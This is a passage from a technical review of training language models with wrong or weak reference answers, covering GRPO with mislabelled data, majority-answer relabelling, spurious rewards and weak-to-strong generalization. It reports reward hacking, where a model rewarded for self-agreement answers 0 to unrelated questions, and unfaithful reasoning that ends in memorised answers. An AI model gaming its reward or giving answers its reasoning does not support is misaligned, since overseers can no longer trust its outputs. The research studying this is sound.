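Suppose the stored answer to the AIME problem were 155 instead of 110. In a group of eight attempts, three reach 155, two reach 110 and three reach other numbers. GRPO gives the attempts that reached 155 an advantage of 1.29 and all the others −0.77, including the two right ones. Now suppose a typing error had left 611 as the stored answer. No attempt matches it, so the model learns nothing, and the only cost is the computing time spent on the problem. (The index J for this one problem is 0 with 611 stored and −0.5 with 155.)

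In practice, the boundary between active and inactive answers depends on how many attempts the model makes. Formally, an answer is active if its probability is above zero, but a language model gives almost any short number some tiny probability. A wrong answer with a 1% chance per attempt turns up in about 8% of groups of eight. When it does, it usually appears only once, and that attempt receives the largest possible push, 2.65.

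To compare the two cases, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the reference answers. For inactive errors, they stored strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they stored a wrong answer that the model had just given, since a fixed wrong answer would not always have appeared. If each of 400 fixed wrong answers had a 50% chance of appearing in any one attempt, the chance that all 400 appeared within eight attempts per problem would be only 21%. The simulated active errors are therefore harsher than real ones, because the stored answer is updated to match the model's current mistakes, while a real reference answer stays the same as the model changes.

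### Replacing the stored answer with the majority answer

Wrong reference answers do not hold the model back at first. Yang and colleagues found that when half the answers were wrong, the model's most common answer became right about as quickly on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, and the two groups separated only later. They attribute this to shared parameters. A model that learns from a correctly labelled problem to extend every remainder will also do so on a mislabelled one.

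Their theory gives a critical share of wrong answers below which this help outweighs the harm:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n},$$

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how far an update on one problem helps with another. If the advantages are equal in size and γ is 0.5, the critical share is one third. The theory assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong stored one. That fails on a hard problem where the model stops at 155 more often than it reaches 110.

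The early improvement means that the model's own answers can reveal which stored answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues turned this into a method called online label refinement:

1. At each pass over the data, the program finds the most common answer among the eight attempts at a problem and records its share of the attempts.
2. For the first few passes, it keeps using the stored answers.
3. After that, it fits a straight line to the recorded shares and replaces the stored answer with the majority answer if two conditions hold. The line must rise by more than 0.05 per pass, and the current majority answer must also be the one that has held the majority most often so far.
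4. If either condition fails, it uses the stored answer.

Suppose 110 was the majority answer to the AIME problem in six successive passes, appearing in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the eight attempts. The line fitted to its share of the attempts rises by 0.079 per pass, so 110 replaces the stored answer, 155. The program repeats the test at every pass, so it can return to the stored answer if the new answer's share levels off.

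Both conditions test whether the model is settling on an answer, not whether that answer is right. If the model were settling on 155, that answer would pass too. Rahman and colleagues showed how this can go wrong when nothing else restrains the model. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions for agreeing with its own majority answer, without using any stored answers. Late in training, the model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for an unrelated mechanics question, since giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement. An answer of 0 that spreads this way would meet both of Yang and colleagues' conditions.

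The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, without and then with relabelling. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of wrong answers | Answers the model never gives | Answers the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% → 44.9% | 38.2% → 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% → 44.4% | 37.0% → 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% → 44.9% | 35.5% → 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% → 38.9% | 35.0% → 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% → 37.4% | 21.7% → 25.1% |

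Without relabelling, wrong reference answers that the model never gives did limited damage. With only 80 correctly labelled problems left, training still raised accuracy by 11 points. Active errors did more damage at every error rate, and at 90% they left the model less accurate than before training. The table has no run with all answers correct, so it doesn't show the full loss of accuracy from the errors.

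Relabelling helped in every row, but the size of the gain is doubtful because it depends on the slope threshold. When half the answers were wrong and the errors were active, relabelling raised accuracy by 6.4 points at a threshold of 0.05. At five other thresholds between 0 and 0.2, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.9. For inactive errors, the gain was 8.8 points at 0.05 and between 1.6 and 4.1 at the other thresholds. A real effect would probably not peak so sharply, and someone with only unreliable answers would have no trustworthy test scores to choose the threshold with. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.2 points on mathematics with active errors and 0.3 with inactive ones, but its gains on science and general knowledge were larger, at 7.2 and 1.5.

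Training on the majority answer alone, ignoring the stored answers, reached 36.9% on mathematics, slightly better than training with half the answers wrong. It averaged 57.7% on the three tests outside mathematics, against 53.9% for relabelling with active errors.

Yang and colleagues leave out problems the model cannot answer correctly, because the method has to find a correct answer among the model's attempts.

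### Training on answers that are all wrong

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can improve even when every reference answer is a wrong one that it produced itself. They replaced all the reference answers in DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to Zhu and Kang, the model's MATH-500 score rose by up to 24 points and came within 5 points of the score after training on correct answers. Random rewards worked nearly as well for this model, as the previous section showed.

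Researchers have several explanations for how a model can improve without information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* describes one based on clipping, which limits the credit for changing a token's probability. With clipping, random rewards do not cancel out exactly, and the remainder strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of program code. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to matter and attribute the improvement to the strength of the original model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training on random rewards with clipping mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

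Memorization is another possible explanation. Qwen2.5-Math's developers acknowledged possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are very similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving memorized answers. This would explain why, before reinforcement learning, the model scored poorly on problems it had already seen.

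*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further, training versions of the open model OLMo-2 with random tokens in place of the questions and rewards assigned by coin toss. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With the random tokens alone, the outcome was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from this training, so it must have made an existing ability easier to elicit. This leaves open how much of the 24-point gain in Shao and colleagues' result came from the stored answers and how much any reward would have produced.

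### Zhu and Kang's re-examination

Zhu and Kang first examined the data from Shao and colleagues' simulation and found that eight of 20 supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checker treated equal expressions as different.

To remove right answers from the supposedly wrong ones, they collected every valid answer from GPT-5 Pro and checked for matches, first with a rule-based program and then with GPT-5 as a judge. They inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, rewrote its instructions to fix the mistakes, and found no mistakes in a new sample of 100. This puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. The procedure discarded 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

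The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if 16.4% of the answers were right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unrepresentative by chance or the procedure missed some right answers. If it missed some, training on truly wrong answers would do more harm than Zhu and Kang measured.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for about 600 steps, using 16 attempts per problem. They compared training on the cleaned set of wrong answers with training on correct answers and with rewarding any answer put in the required box.

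- Training on the wrong answers gave scores 9.0 points lower than training on correct answers on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). On MATH-500 that is 45 problems, and on the 60 AIME problems it is only six.
- The wrong answers did no better than the format reward, and on some tests did worse, by 1.2 to 5.6 points.
- Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as stored answers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained self.

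The format comparison is the most informative because it tests whether the wrong answers added anything. Any reward that goes to attempts with a boxed answer teaches the model to box its answers, which helps on the test because the test program can't mark an answer it fails to find. The wrong answers seem to have taught the model nothing more. Training on them also narrowed what the model could do. The trained model beat the untrained one with a single attempt per problem, but its pass@k over several attempts was up to 6.1 points lower. Training on correct answers raised pass@k.

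The result for random numbers seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, since a model should rarely reach a random number between 1 and 1,000. But when a single attempt in a group of 16 does match, it has an advantage of 3.87, and its reasoning has nearly always gone wrong or ended in a guess. Over hundreds of steps, these rare, large updates towards bad reasoning could do more harm than strings that no attempt ever matches. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

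The model learned its own mistakes easily. Its rewards during training were about two and a half times as high with wrong reference answers as with correct ones, because the model had produced the wrong answers itself. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens after training on wrong answers, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones.

The accuracy loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the reference answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang also tested five alternatives to plain GRPO with half the answers wrong. None improved accuracy by more than 2 points across all the tests, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct answers. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true error rate. It assumes that the error rate is uniform, but here the errors are concentrated in the problems with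 wrong reference answers, where they affect every attempt.

### Human mistakes in database queries

BIRD allows a test without artificial corruption because real annotators made its errors. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on 600 original examples and separately on the corrected versions. On corrected test questions, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not help consistently.

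With roughly 500 test questions, one score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest gap alone would be weak evidence. But all five models showed a gap in the same direction. These models were also far larger than those in most other experiments here, so using a bigger model doesn't seem to prevent the problem. The experiment used one task and 600 training examples, so it does not show whether a larger training set would reduce the effect of the errors.

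### Where Qwen tolerates wrong answers and Llama does not

Rahman and colleagues reached a milder conclusion. They trained Qwen and Llama models, mostly with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. To mislabel a problem, they collected 96 attempts from the model and used its most frequent wrong answer as the reference answer. Every such answer is active, and is probably the wrong answer the model gives most often.

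When up to 30% of the reference answers were wrong, most models scored close to how they did with correct answers. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong. The Llama models got worse on the same subjects once 50% of the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same regardless of how many answers were wrong. It learned to give the reference answers whether they were right or wrong.

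### Reward saturation

Rahman and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the reward during training. They count training as saturated once the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. If it peaks at 0.90, training saturates when the reward first reaches 0.891. Training beyond that point usually helps little.

In the clearest demonstration, they trained models on just eight mathematics problems with correct answers:

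| Model | Step at which the reward saturated | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

An appendix lists 42.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same measure. Llama memorised the eight problems quickly but learned little that carried over to other problems, and it needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully. The models that saturated fastest with correct answers were also generally the least robust to wrong ones.

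The timing of saturation distinguishes Llama from Qwen, but it does not correctly rank the two Qwen models by gain, because the one that saturated earlier gained more. Qwen's gain seems to depend little on the content of the training data. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.0 points.

### Reasoning faithfulness

To explain why some models saturate quickly, Rahman and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. A faithful solution can still be wrong. Solution A to the AIME problem is faithful because its steps lead to its answer, 127. A solution would be unfaithful if it derived 155, 110, 179 and 134 but gave 42 as the final answer.

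Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of eight problems at selected points in training, and OpenAI's o3 model graded each response as supported, partly supported or unsupported. On mathematics, the reasoning supported far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's, so Llama was often giving a memorised answer after an unrelated argument. Llama's solutions on the training problems were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the cause, but most of the varied solutions were unfaithful.

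The measure has weaknesses. o3's grades agreed substantially with those of two other models (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but this was checked on only 16 solutions, which is few for such a difficult judgement. On science, nearly all models were faithful, so Rahman and colleagues had to combine faithfulness with variety to recover the ranking. Unfaithful reasoning could also be a result of rapid saturation as well as a reason for it, because a model that has memorised eight answers will write reasoning that doesn't support them.

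### What fine-tuning on reasoning traces changed

Rahman and colleagues therefore tried to make a model more faithful before reinforcement learning. They first trained some versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They then gave every version supervised fine-tuning on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the final write-up. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to each version in separate runs with 70% of the stored answers wrong, with only eight problems, and with majority-answer rewards.

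| Preparation | Result of reinforcement learning with 70% wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Extra reading and reasoning traces | Clear gains, the best of the four |
| Extra reading and final write-ups only | Modest gains |
| Reasoning traces only | No meaningful gain |
| Final write-ups only | No gain, or a loss |

Fine-tuning on traces raised faithfulness and delayed saturation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for learning under weak supervision and that extra reading amplifies its effect. Their runs with eight problems and with majority-answer rewards support this conclusion. The runs with wrong answers fit it less well, because the model improved only with extra reading, whether or not it had been fine-tuned on traces. For tolerance of wrong answers, the model's previous knowledge of mathematics seems to have mattered at least as much as fine-tuning on traces.

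This remedy still needs good labels, but at an earlier stage. Rahman and colleagues kept only traces whose final answers were correct, so they needed the answers to 43,500 problems. Getting them may be feasible if those problems are easier than the ones with unreliable answers. Supervised fine-tuning tolerates many wrong final answers, as shown earlier, so traces with some errors might also work, but Rahman and colleagues did not test them.

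### How much the designs explain

The four studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Shao and colleagues | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Mainly Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Problems | About 15,300 | 12,769 | Usually 2,048 | 800, or 4,000 in one test |
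| Wrong answer | The model's own wrong answers, at least 16% of them right | The same set after cleaning | The model's most frequent wrong answer | A wrong answer the model has just given, or a string it never writes |
| Share wrong | 100% | 10% to 100% | Up to 90% or more | 10% to 90% |
| Main comparison | Correct answers | Correct answers and a format reward | Correct answers and the untrained model | The same wrong answers without relabelling |

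Much of the conflict between Rahman and colleagues and Zhu and Kang comes from the comparison each chose. Rahman and colleagues stress how much a model still gains when some answers are wrong, while Zhu and Kang stress how much less it gains than with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from eight correctly labelled problems. If Zhu and Kang's losses grow evenly with the share of wrong answers, training with 70% wrong answers would reduce a gain of that size by about 7 points, to 23, which is still most of the gain.

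The share of wrong answers also matters. If 70% of 2,048 answers are wrong, about 600 are still correct. Eight problems were enough to produce most of Qwen's gain, so 600 may well be enough too, provided that the wrong answers do not outweigh them. Zhu and Kang's main result, by contrast, comes from a set with no correct answers.

Cleaning the data accounts for only part of the difference between Shao and colleagues' results and Zhu and Kang's. On MATH-500, the gap between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones was less than 5 points in the earlier study and 9 points in the later one. By the same even-growth estimate, changing 16% of the answers from right to wrong lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points, less than half of the change in the gap. The rest may come from the training set-up or from chance. The right answers hidden in Shao and colleagues' data are a flaw, but they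 probably don't explain the whole 24-point gain. Zhu and Kang's format reward explains more of it.

Rahman and colleagues may have overstated their error rates for the same reason. They judged attempts with the stored answers and a rule-based checker, so a valid alternative answer would count as wrong. A model's most frequent "wrong" answer is especially likely to be right, because right answers tend to recur across attempts. If 16% of the mislabelled answers were right, a reported error rate of 70% would really be 59%.

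None of this explains why Llama failed where Qwen succeeded, since both went through the same procedure. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much mathematical text each model had been trained on, and the gains from further training on such text support them. Learning the answer format may also have played a part. The Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, because the base versions did not reliably give answers in the required form. The Qwen models were base models, so they could still gain from learning to present an answer, and a wrong reference answer teaches that almost as well as a right one. Running a format reward beside each wrong-answer run, as Zhu and Kang did, would show how much of Qwen's tolerance of wrong answers comes from learning the format.

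## Annotators weaker than the model they train

In the experiments on wrong reference answers, researchers mostly chose how many labels would be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the mistakes came from the annotator's own limits. The OpenAI team had small language models label the training data for much larger ones. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, but the setup applies to any problem that is too hard for its annotator.

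### The share of the gap recovered

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, which makes it a competent but limited annotator. It then labels examples it has not seen.
2. They fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with a perfect annotator.

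They then measure how far the student has moved from the annotator's accuracy towards the ceiling:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{annotator}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{annotator}}.$$

The share of the gap recovered is 0% when the student is no better than its annotator and 100% when it matches the ceiling model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-2 as the annotator and Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, as the student. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the annotator was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so the student recovered 13.2/28.7 = 46% of the gap. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the annotator scored 64.9%, the student 65.9% and the ceiling model 89.9%, so the student recovered only 4%.

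### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. None of their tasks involved writing a solution.

| Task | What the label states | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Which of two classes is right | Over 20% even with very weak annotators, often over 50% for the largest students |
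| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest annotators, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

When a small model taught them, larger students reached a larger share of their ability on the language questions but a smaller share on chess. Choosing between two answers to a language question is very different from solving a competition problem. Chess is perhaps the closer comparison, because the student has to produce a move.

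Burns and colleagues improved on plain fine-tuning in three ways, but none worked on every task. One was to train a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. This helped on chess, helped slightly on language questions and did nothing for reward modelling. Another was to fine-tune the student without labels to improve its internal representation of the task, and this worked best for reward modelling.

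The third was a confidence loss, which mixes the annotator's label with the student's prediction. Suppose the annotator puts the probability that an answer is right at 0.3, while the student puts it at 0.8. The student's 0.8 is rounded to 1 and averaged with the annotator's 0.3, so the training target becomes 0.65, which favours "right". With the smallest annotator and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse. When Lang and colleagues tried it with GPT-2 and Qwen-14B, it raised the share on SciQ from 46% to 61% but left the student below its annotator on BoolQ. Training a student on its own predictions also reinforces its mistakes, as happens when a model's majority answer becomes the reference.

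### Why a student can outperform its labels

Suppose a small model labels 1,000 answers as right or wrong and makes 250 mistakes. If the student's earlier training has already taught it something close to the difference between right and wrong answers, a small adjustment that ties the labels to this distinction matches 750 of them. To match the other 250, the student must learn when the small model gets confused, and little in its earlier training prepared it for that. With limited data and few passes over it, training ends before the student has learned many of these mistakes.

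The agreement between student and annotator supports this account. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students agreed with their annotators more often than the annotators were right, so they copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer, although they had more capacity to do so. In a test with artificial labels, students performed better when the mistakes in the labels were harder to imitate.

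Copying also grows with training. When the student was much larger than its annotator, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language questions and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment takes correct labels. With unlimited data the student should end up imitating the annotator perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar warning from theory: the student's errors depend on how accurate and well calibrated the annotator is, and training too long on weak labels makes them worse. (An annotator is well calibrated if its labels are right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.)

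If earlier training explains the gain, a student without it should gain nothing. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on hundreds of versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points during pre-training. Early versions did not outperform their annotators, but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. This fits the finding that extra training on mathematical text made Llama models more tolerant of wrong reference answers.

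Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a possible mechanism for small two-layer networks. At the start, the student's representation identifies which part of its internal space contains the feature the task needs, but not the feature itself. Training on the weak labels then finds the feature. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of that part, rather than with the size of the whole input. If the input has 10,000 dimensions and the relevant part has 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples. The proof guarantees only that the student's error falls to about the annotator's own, so it explains why the student learns quickly better than why it surpasses the annotator.

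### The misfit formula

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how large the improvement must be under certain conditions. Their labels are numbers, such as marks, instead of classes. If D(a, b) is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

$$D(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le D(\text{annotator}, \text{truth}) - D(\text{student}, \text{annotator}).$$

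The last term is the misfit, the part of the annotator's labels that the student does not reproduce after training. The student's error is lower than the annotator's by at least that amount.

Suppose four proofs deserve marks of 10, 10, 20 and 20. The student's internal representation does not distinguish the first proof from the second, or the third from the fourth, so the student must give both proofs in each pair the same mark.

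| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | |
| Annotator A | 14 | 8 | 23 | 19 | 7.5 |
| Student trained on A | 11 | 11 | 21 | 21 | 1 |

The student does best by averaging A's marks within each pair. This removes A's inconsistency between similar proofs but keeps A's habit of marking one point too high. The student's misfit is (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5, and 7.5 − 6.5 = 1, which is its error.

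The proof is geometric. Training finds the predictions closest to the annotator's in the set of all predictions the student can express. If that set contains the truth and every mixture of any two of its members, the lines from the student's predictions to the truth and to the annotator's predictions meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. The mixture condition holds when fine-tuning changes only the last layer of the network, but not in general when it changes the whole network.

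*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the loss normally used for classification. It also weakens the mixture condition, but this adds an error term that shrinks as more student models are combined.

Computing the misfit doesn't require correct labels, but a large misfit is a good sign only if the student can express the truth. Suppose A's marks of 14, 8, 23 and 19 had been correct. The misfit would still be 6.5, but the student would be worse than its annotator by that amount. On a problem type that the student does not understand, a large misfit may mean that it has failed to learn something the annotator knows. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their result for students that can only approximate the truth, with added error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the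 number of labels grows.

### The most accurate annotator need not be the best

Now suppose annotator B marks every proof 2 points too high, giving 12, 12, 22 and 22. B's average squared error is 4, so B is clearly more accurate than A. But B gives similar proofs the same mark, so the student can reproduce every mark, including the error. Its average squared error is also 4, compared with 1 for the student trained on A.

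Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can happen quite generally. When the student acts as it does in the example, its error is

$$\text{student's error} = \text{floor} + \text{the part of the annotator's error that the student can express},$$

where the floor is the error that would remain after training on correct labels. In the example the floor is 0. Knowing the annotators' accuracy, and even knowing how their mistakes overlap, does not reveal how each error divides into the part that the student absorbs and the part that it drops. In one of their small examples, annotators with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

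Besides step errors, this is another possible reason why teachers with similar rates of wrong answers produced very different students in He and colleagues' experiments. It also qualifies the earlier point that shared mistakes do more harm than scattered ones, since the student drops even a shared mistake that it cannot express.

Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the annotator with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit, which is 1 for A and 4 for B, so their rule picks A correctly. But it needs the annotator's true error, and that takes correct labels. Li and Cai show that the need for such labels is unavoidable. In their example, each problem has three features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. One annotator's label is 2u + z + v and the other's is −2u + z − v. The student can express u and z but not v. The table gives average squared errors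 for two possible truths:

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on annotator 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Annotator 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on annotator 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The annotators' labels and both students' predictions are the same in the two columns, and only the truth differs. Yet annotator 1 is the better teacher in the first case and annotator 2 in the second, and training a student on annotator 1's labels is worthwhile in only one of them. In each case the best choice is to mix the two sets of labels, weighted 5 to 3 in favour of the better teacher, which reduces the student's error to 2. More unlabelled problems would not help to decide which annotator should get the larger weight.

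A modest number of correct labels is enough to make this choice. With m annotators, at most m − 1 unknown quantities affect the choice, however large the student is. The expected loss from choosing badly is at most (m − 1)v²/n, where n is the number of correct labels and v² bounds the typical squared size of a correct label. With four annotators and 300 correct labels, the expected loss is at most 1% of v².

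All of this assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data and did not establish how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

### Keeping only the labels that look trustworthy

Another option is to select among one annotator's labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct. Its input is the weak model's internal activations at the last token of the answer, which may carry signs of an error that the text does not show. They train the network on problems with known answers, use it to score the weak model's answers to other problems, and give the student only the highest-scoring answers.

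For mathematics, they trained the filter on MATH and applied it to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They then trained the students with GRPO, using the answers that passed the filter as reference answers. The table gives the students' accuracy on AIME problems. "Random" means the same number of weak answers without filtering.

| Student | Annotator | Before training | Random weak answers | Filtered weak answers | Correct answers |
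|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

Filtered answers gave 89% to 92% of the improvement that correct answers did, although the first annotator solved under 5% of AIME problems itself. Random weak answers, without the filter, already gave 73% to 85%. The filter's clearest benefit was 2.4 points for the smaller student. It added only 0.6 or 0.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter student, whose three runs with correct answers differ by up to 1.3 points. Qwen models also improve under rewards that carry little information, as the previous section showed, so some of the gain from unfiltered answers may have nothing to do with the annotator's knowledge. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examine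 this possibility in an appendix.

Their percentages are not comparable with Burns and colleagues' share of the gap, because they start from the student's score before training instead of the annotator's score. By the earlier formula, the 8-billion-parameter student in the second row would already have recovered 63% of the gap before training.

The filter helped more on chess. Qwen3-14B learned from the moves of Qwen3-0.6B, which found the right move in 6.9% of puzzles. The student reached 38.1% with a random selection of those moves, 44.1% with a filtered selection and 39.9% with correct moves. Filtered labels could beat correct ones because the filter also changed which puzzles the student saw. When the researchers kept those puzzles and substituted the official moves, the student still reached 43.6%. The filter preferred easier puzzles, but a random selection with the same mix of difficulty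 gave only 35.9%, so ease alone does not account for the gain. Also, some moves that the data set counted as wrong were good, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

Passing labels up a chain of Qwen models, with a filter at each stage, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score further, to 48.2%. The OLMo2 models did less well. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 41.5% with filtered moves and 54.5% with correct ones, so a good filter does not always make up for a weak annotator.

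Lang and colleagues instead train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a given question correctly. When the estimate is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the annotator's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions, so the labels for questions it does not expect to answer correctly barely change. With GPT-2 as the annotator, this method recovered more of the gap than plain fine-tuning on three sets of language questions with two possible answers. The share recovered rose from 46% to 65% on SciQ, from 4% to 15% on BoolQ and from 21% to 35% on CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning about short stories.

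### Whether the filters hold on harder problems

Both filters learn from problems with known answers, so they help with hard problems only if they still work there. The mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues tests this more directly. On Omni-MATH, the filter trained on MATH scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 83% of the time. The figure was 84% for a filter applied to MATH with Gemma 3 1B as the annotator. Filters therefore still seem able to rank answers on harder problems, although the comparison is imperfect because the annotators differed.

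The labels that passed were much worse, however. On MATH 95% of them were correct, and on Omni-MATH 69%. This can happen even if the filter is equally good on both sets, because hard problems leave it fewer right answers to find. Suppose a filter passes half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones:

| Share of the annotator's answers that are right | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|
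| 60% | 94% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 2% | 17% |

On problems the annotator almost never solves, most of what passes the filter is wrong, and adjusting the threshold helps little unless it makes the filter extremely strict.

A small set of trusted answers on the target problems can show where to set the threshold. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the error rate measured on n kept answers, where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. If 2% of 300 kept answers are wrong and δ is 5%, the margin is 7.1 points and the error rate is probably below 9.1%. In their demonstration, a 10% limit on the error rate meant discarding about 84% of the labels. Trusted answers may not exist for problems that nobody available can solve.

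The chess result does not show whether the filter works on harder puzzles, since the researchers trained and applied it on different parts of the same puzzle collection. They also found that filters got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Lang and colleagues say that their estimate of what the student knows carries over to harder questions and from science questions to mathematics, but the students they trained with it answered only language questions.

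### A weaker model as a guide

When a reliable checker exists, the weaker model does not need to supply labels. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the stronger student rewards from a checker and use the weaker model only to speed up learning. They compare the weaker model before and after its own reinforcement learning, which gives a direction of change at each token. The method then enlarges the part of the student's update that lies along that direction, whether it points the same way or the opposite way, and leaves the rest unchanged.

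With a 4-billion-parameter guide and an 8-billion-parameter student, this method reached the guide's performance with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO and kept improving, whereas training the student to match the guide levelled off. The tests covered mathematics, logic puzzles, programming and the use of visual tools. The method reduces the amount of training needed but still requires good rewards, so it doesn't help an annotator who cannot supply reference answers.

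### Many poor labels or a few good ones

Annotators with a fixed budget can often choose between cheap unreliable labels and expensive reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with questions that have two possible answers. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak label, from a model with half a billion parameters, at $0.10. The student, Llama-3-8B, trained on the weak labels first and the correct ones afterwards. They found three regimes:

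- In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64, the budget does not cover enough labels of either kind for training to level off. Weak labels are the better buy because there are ten times as many.
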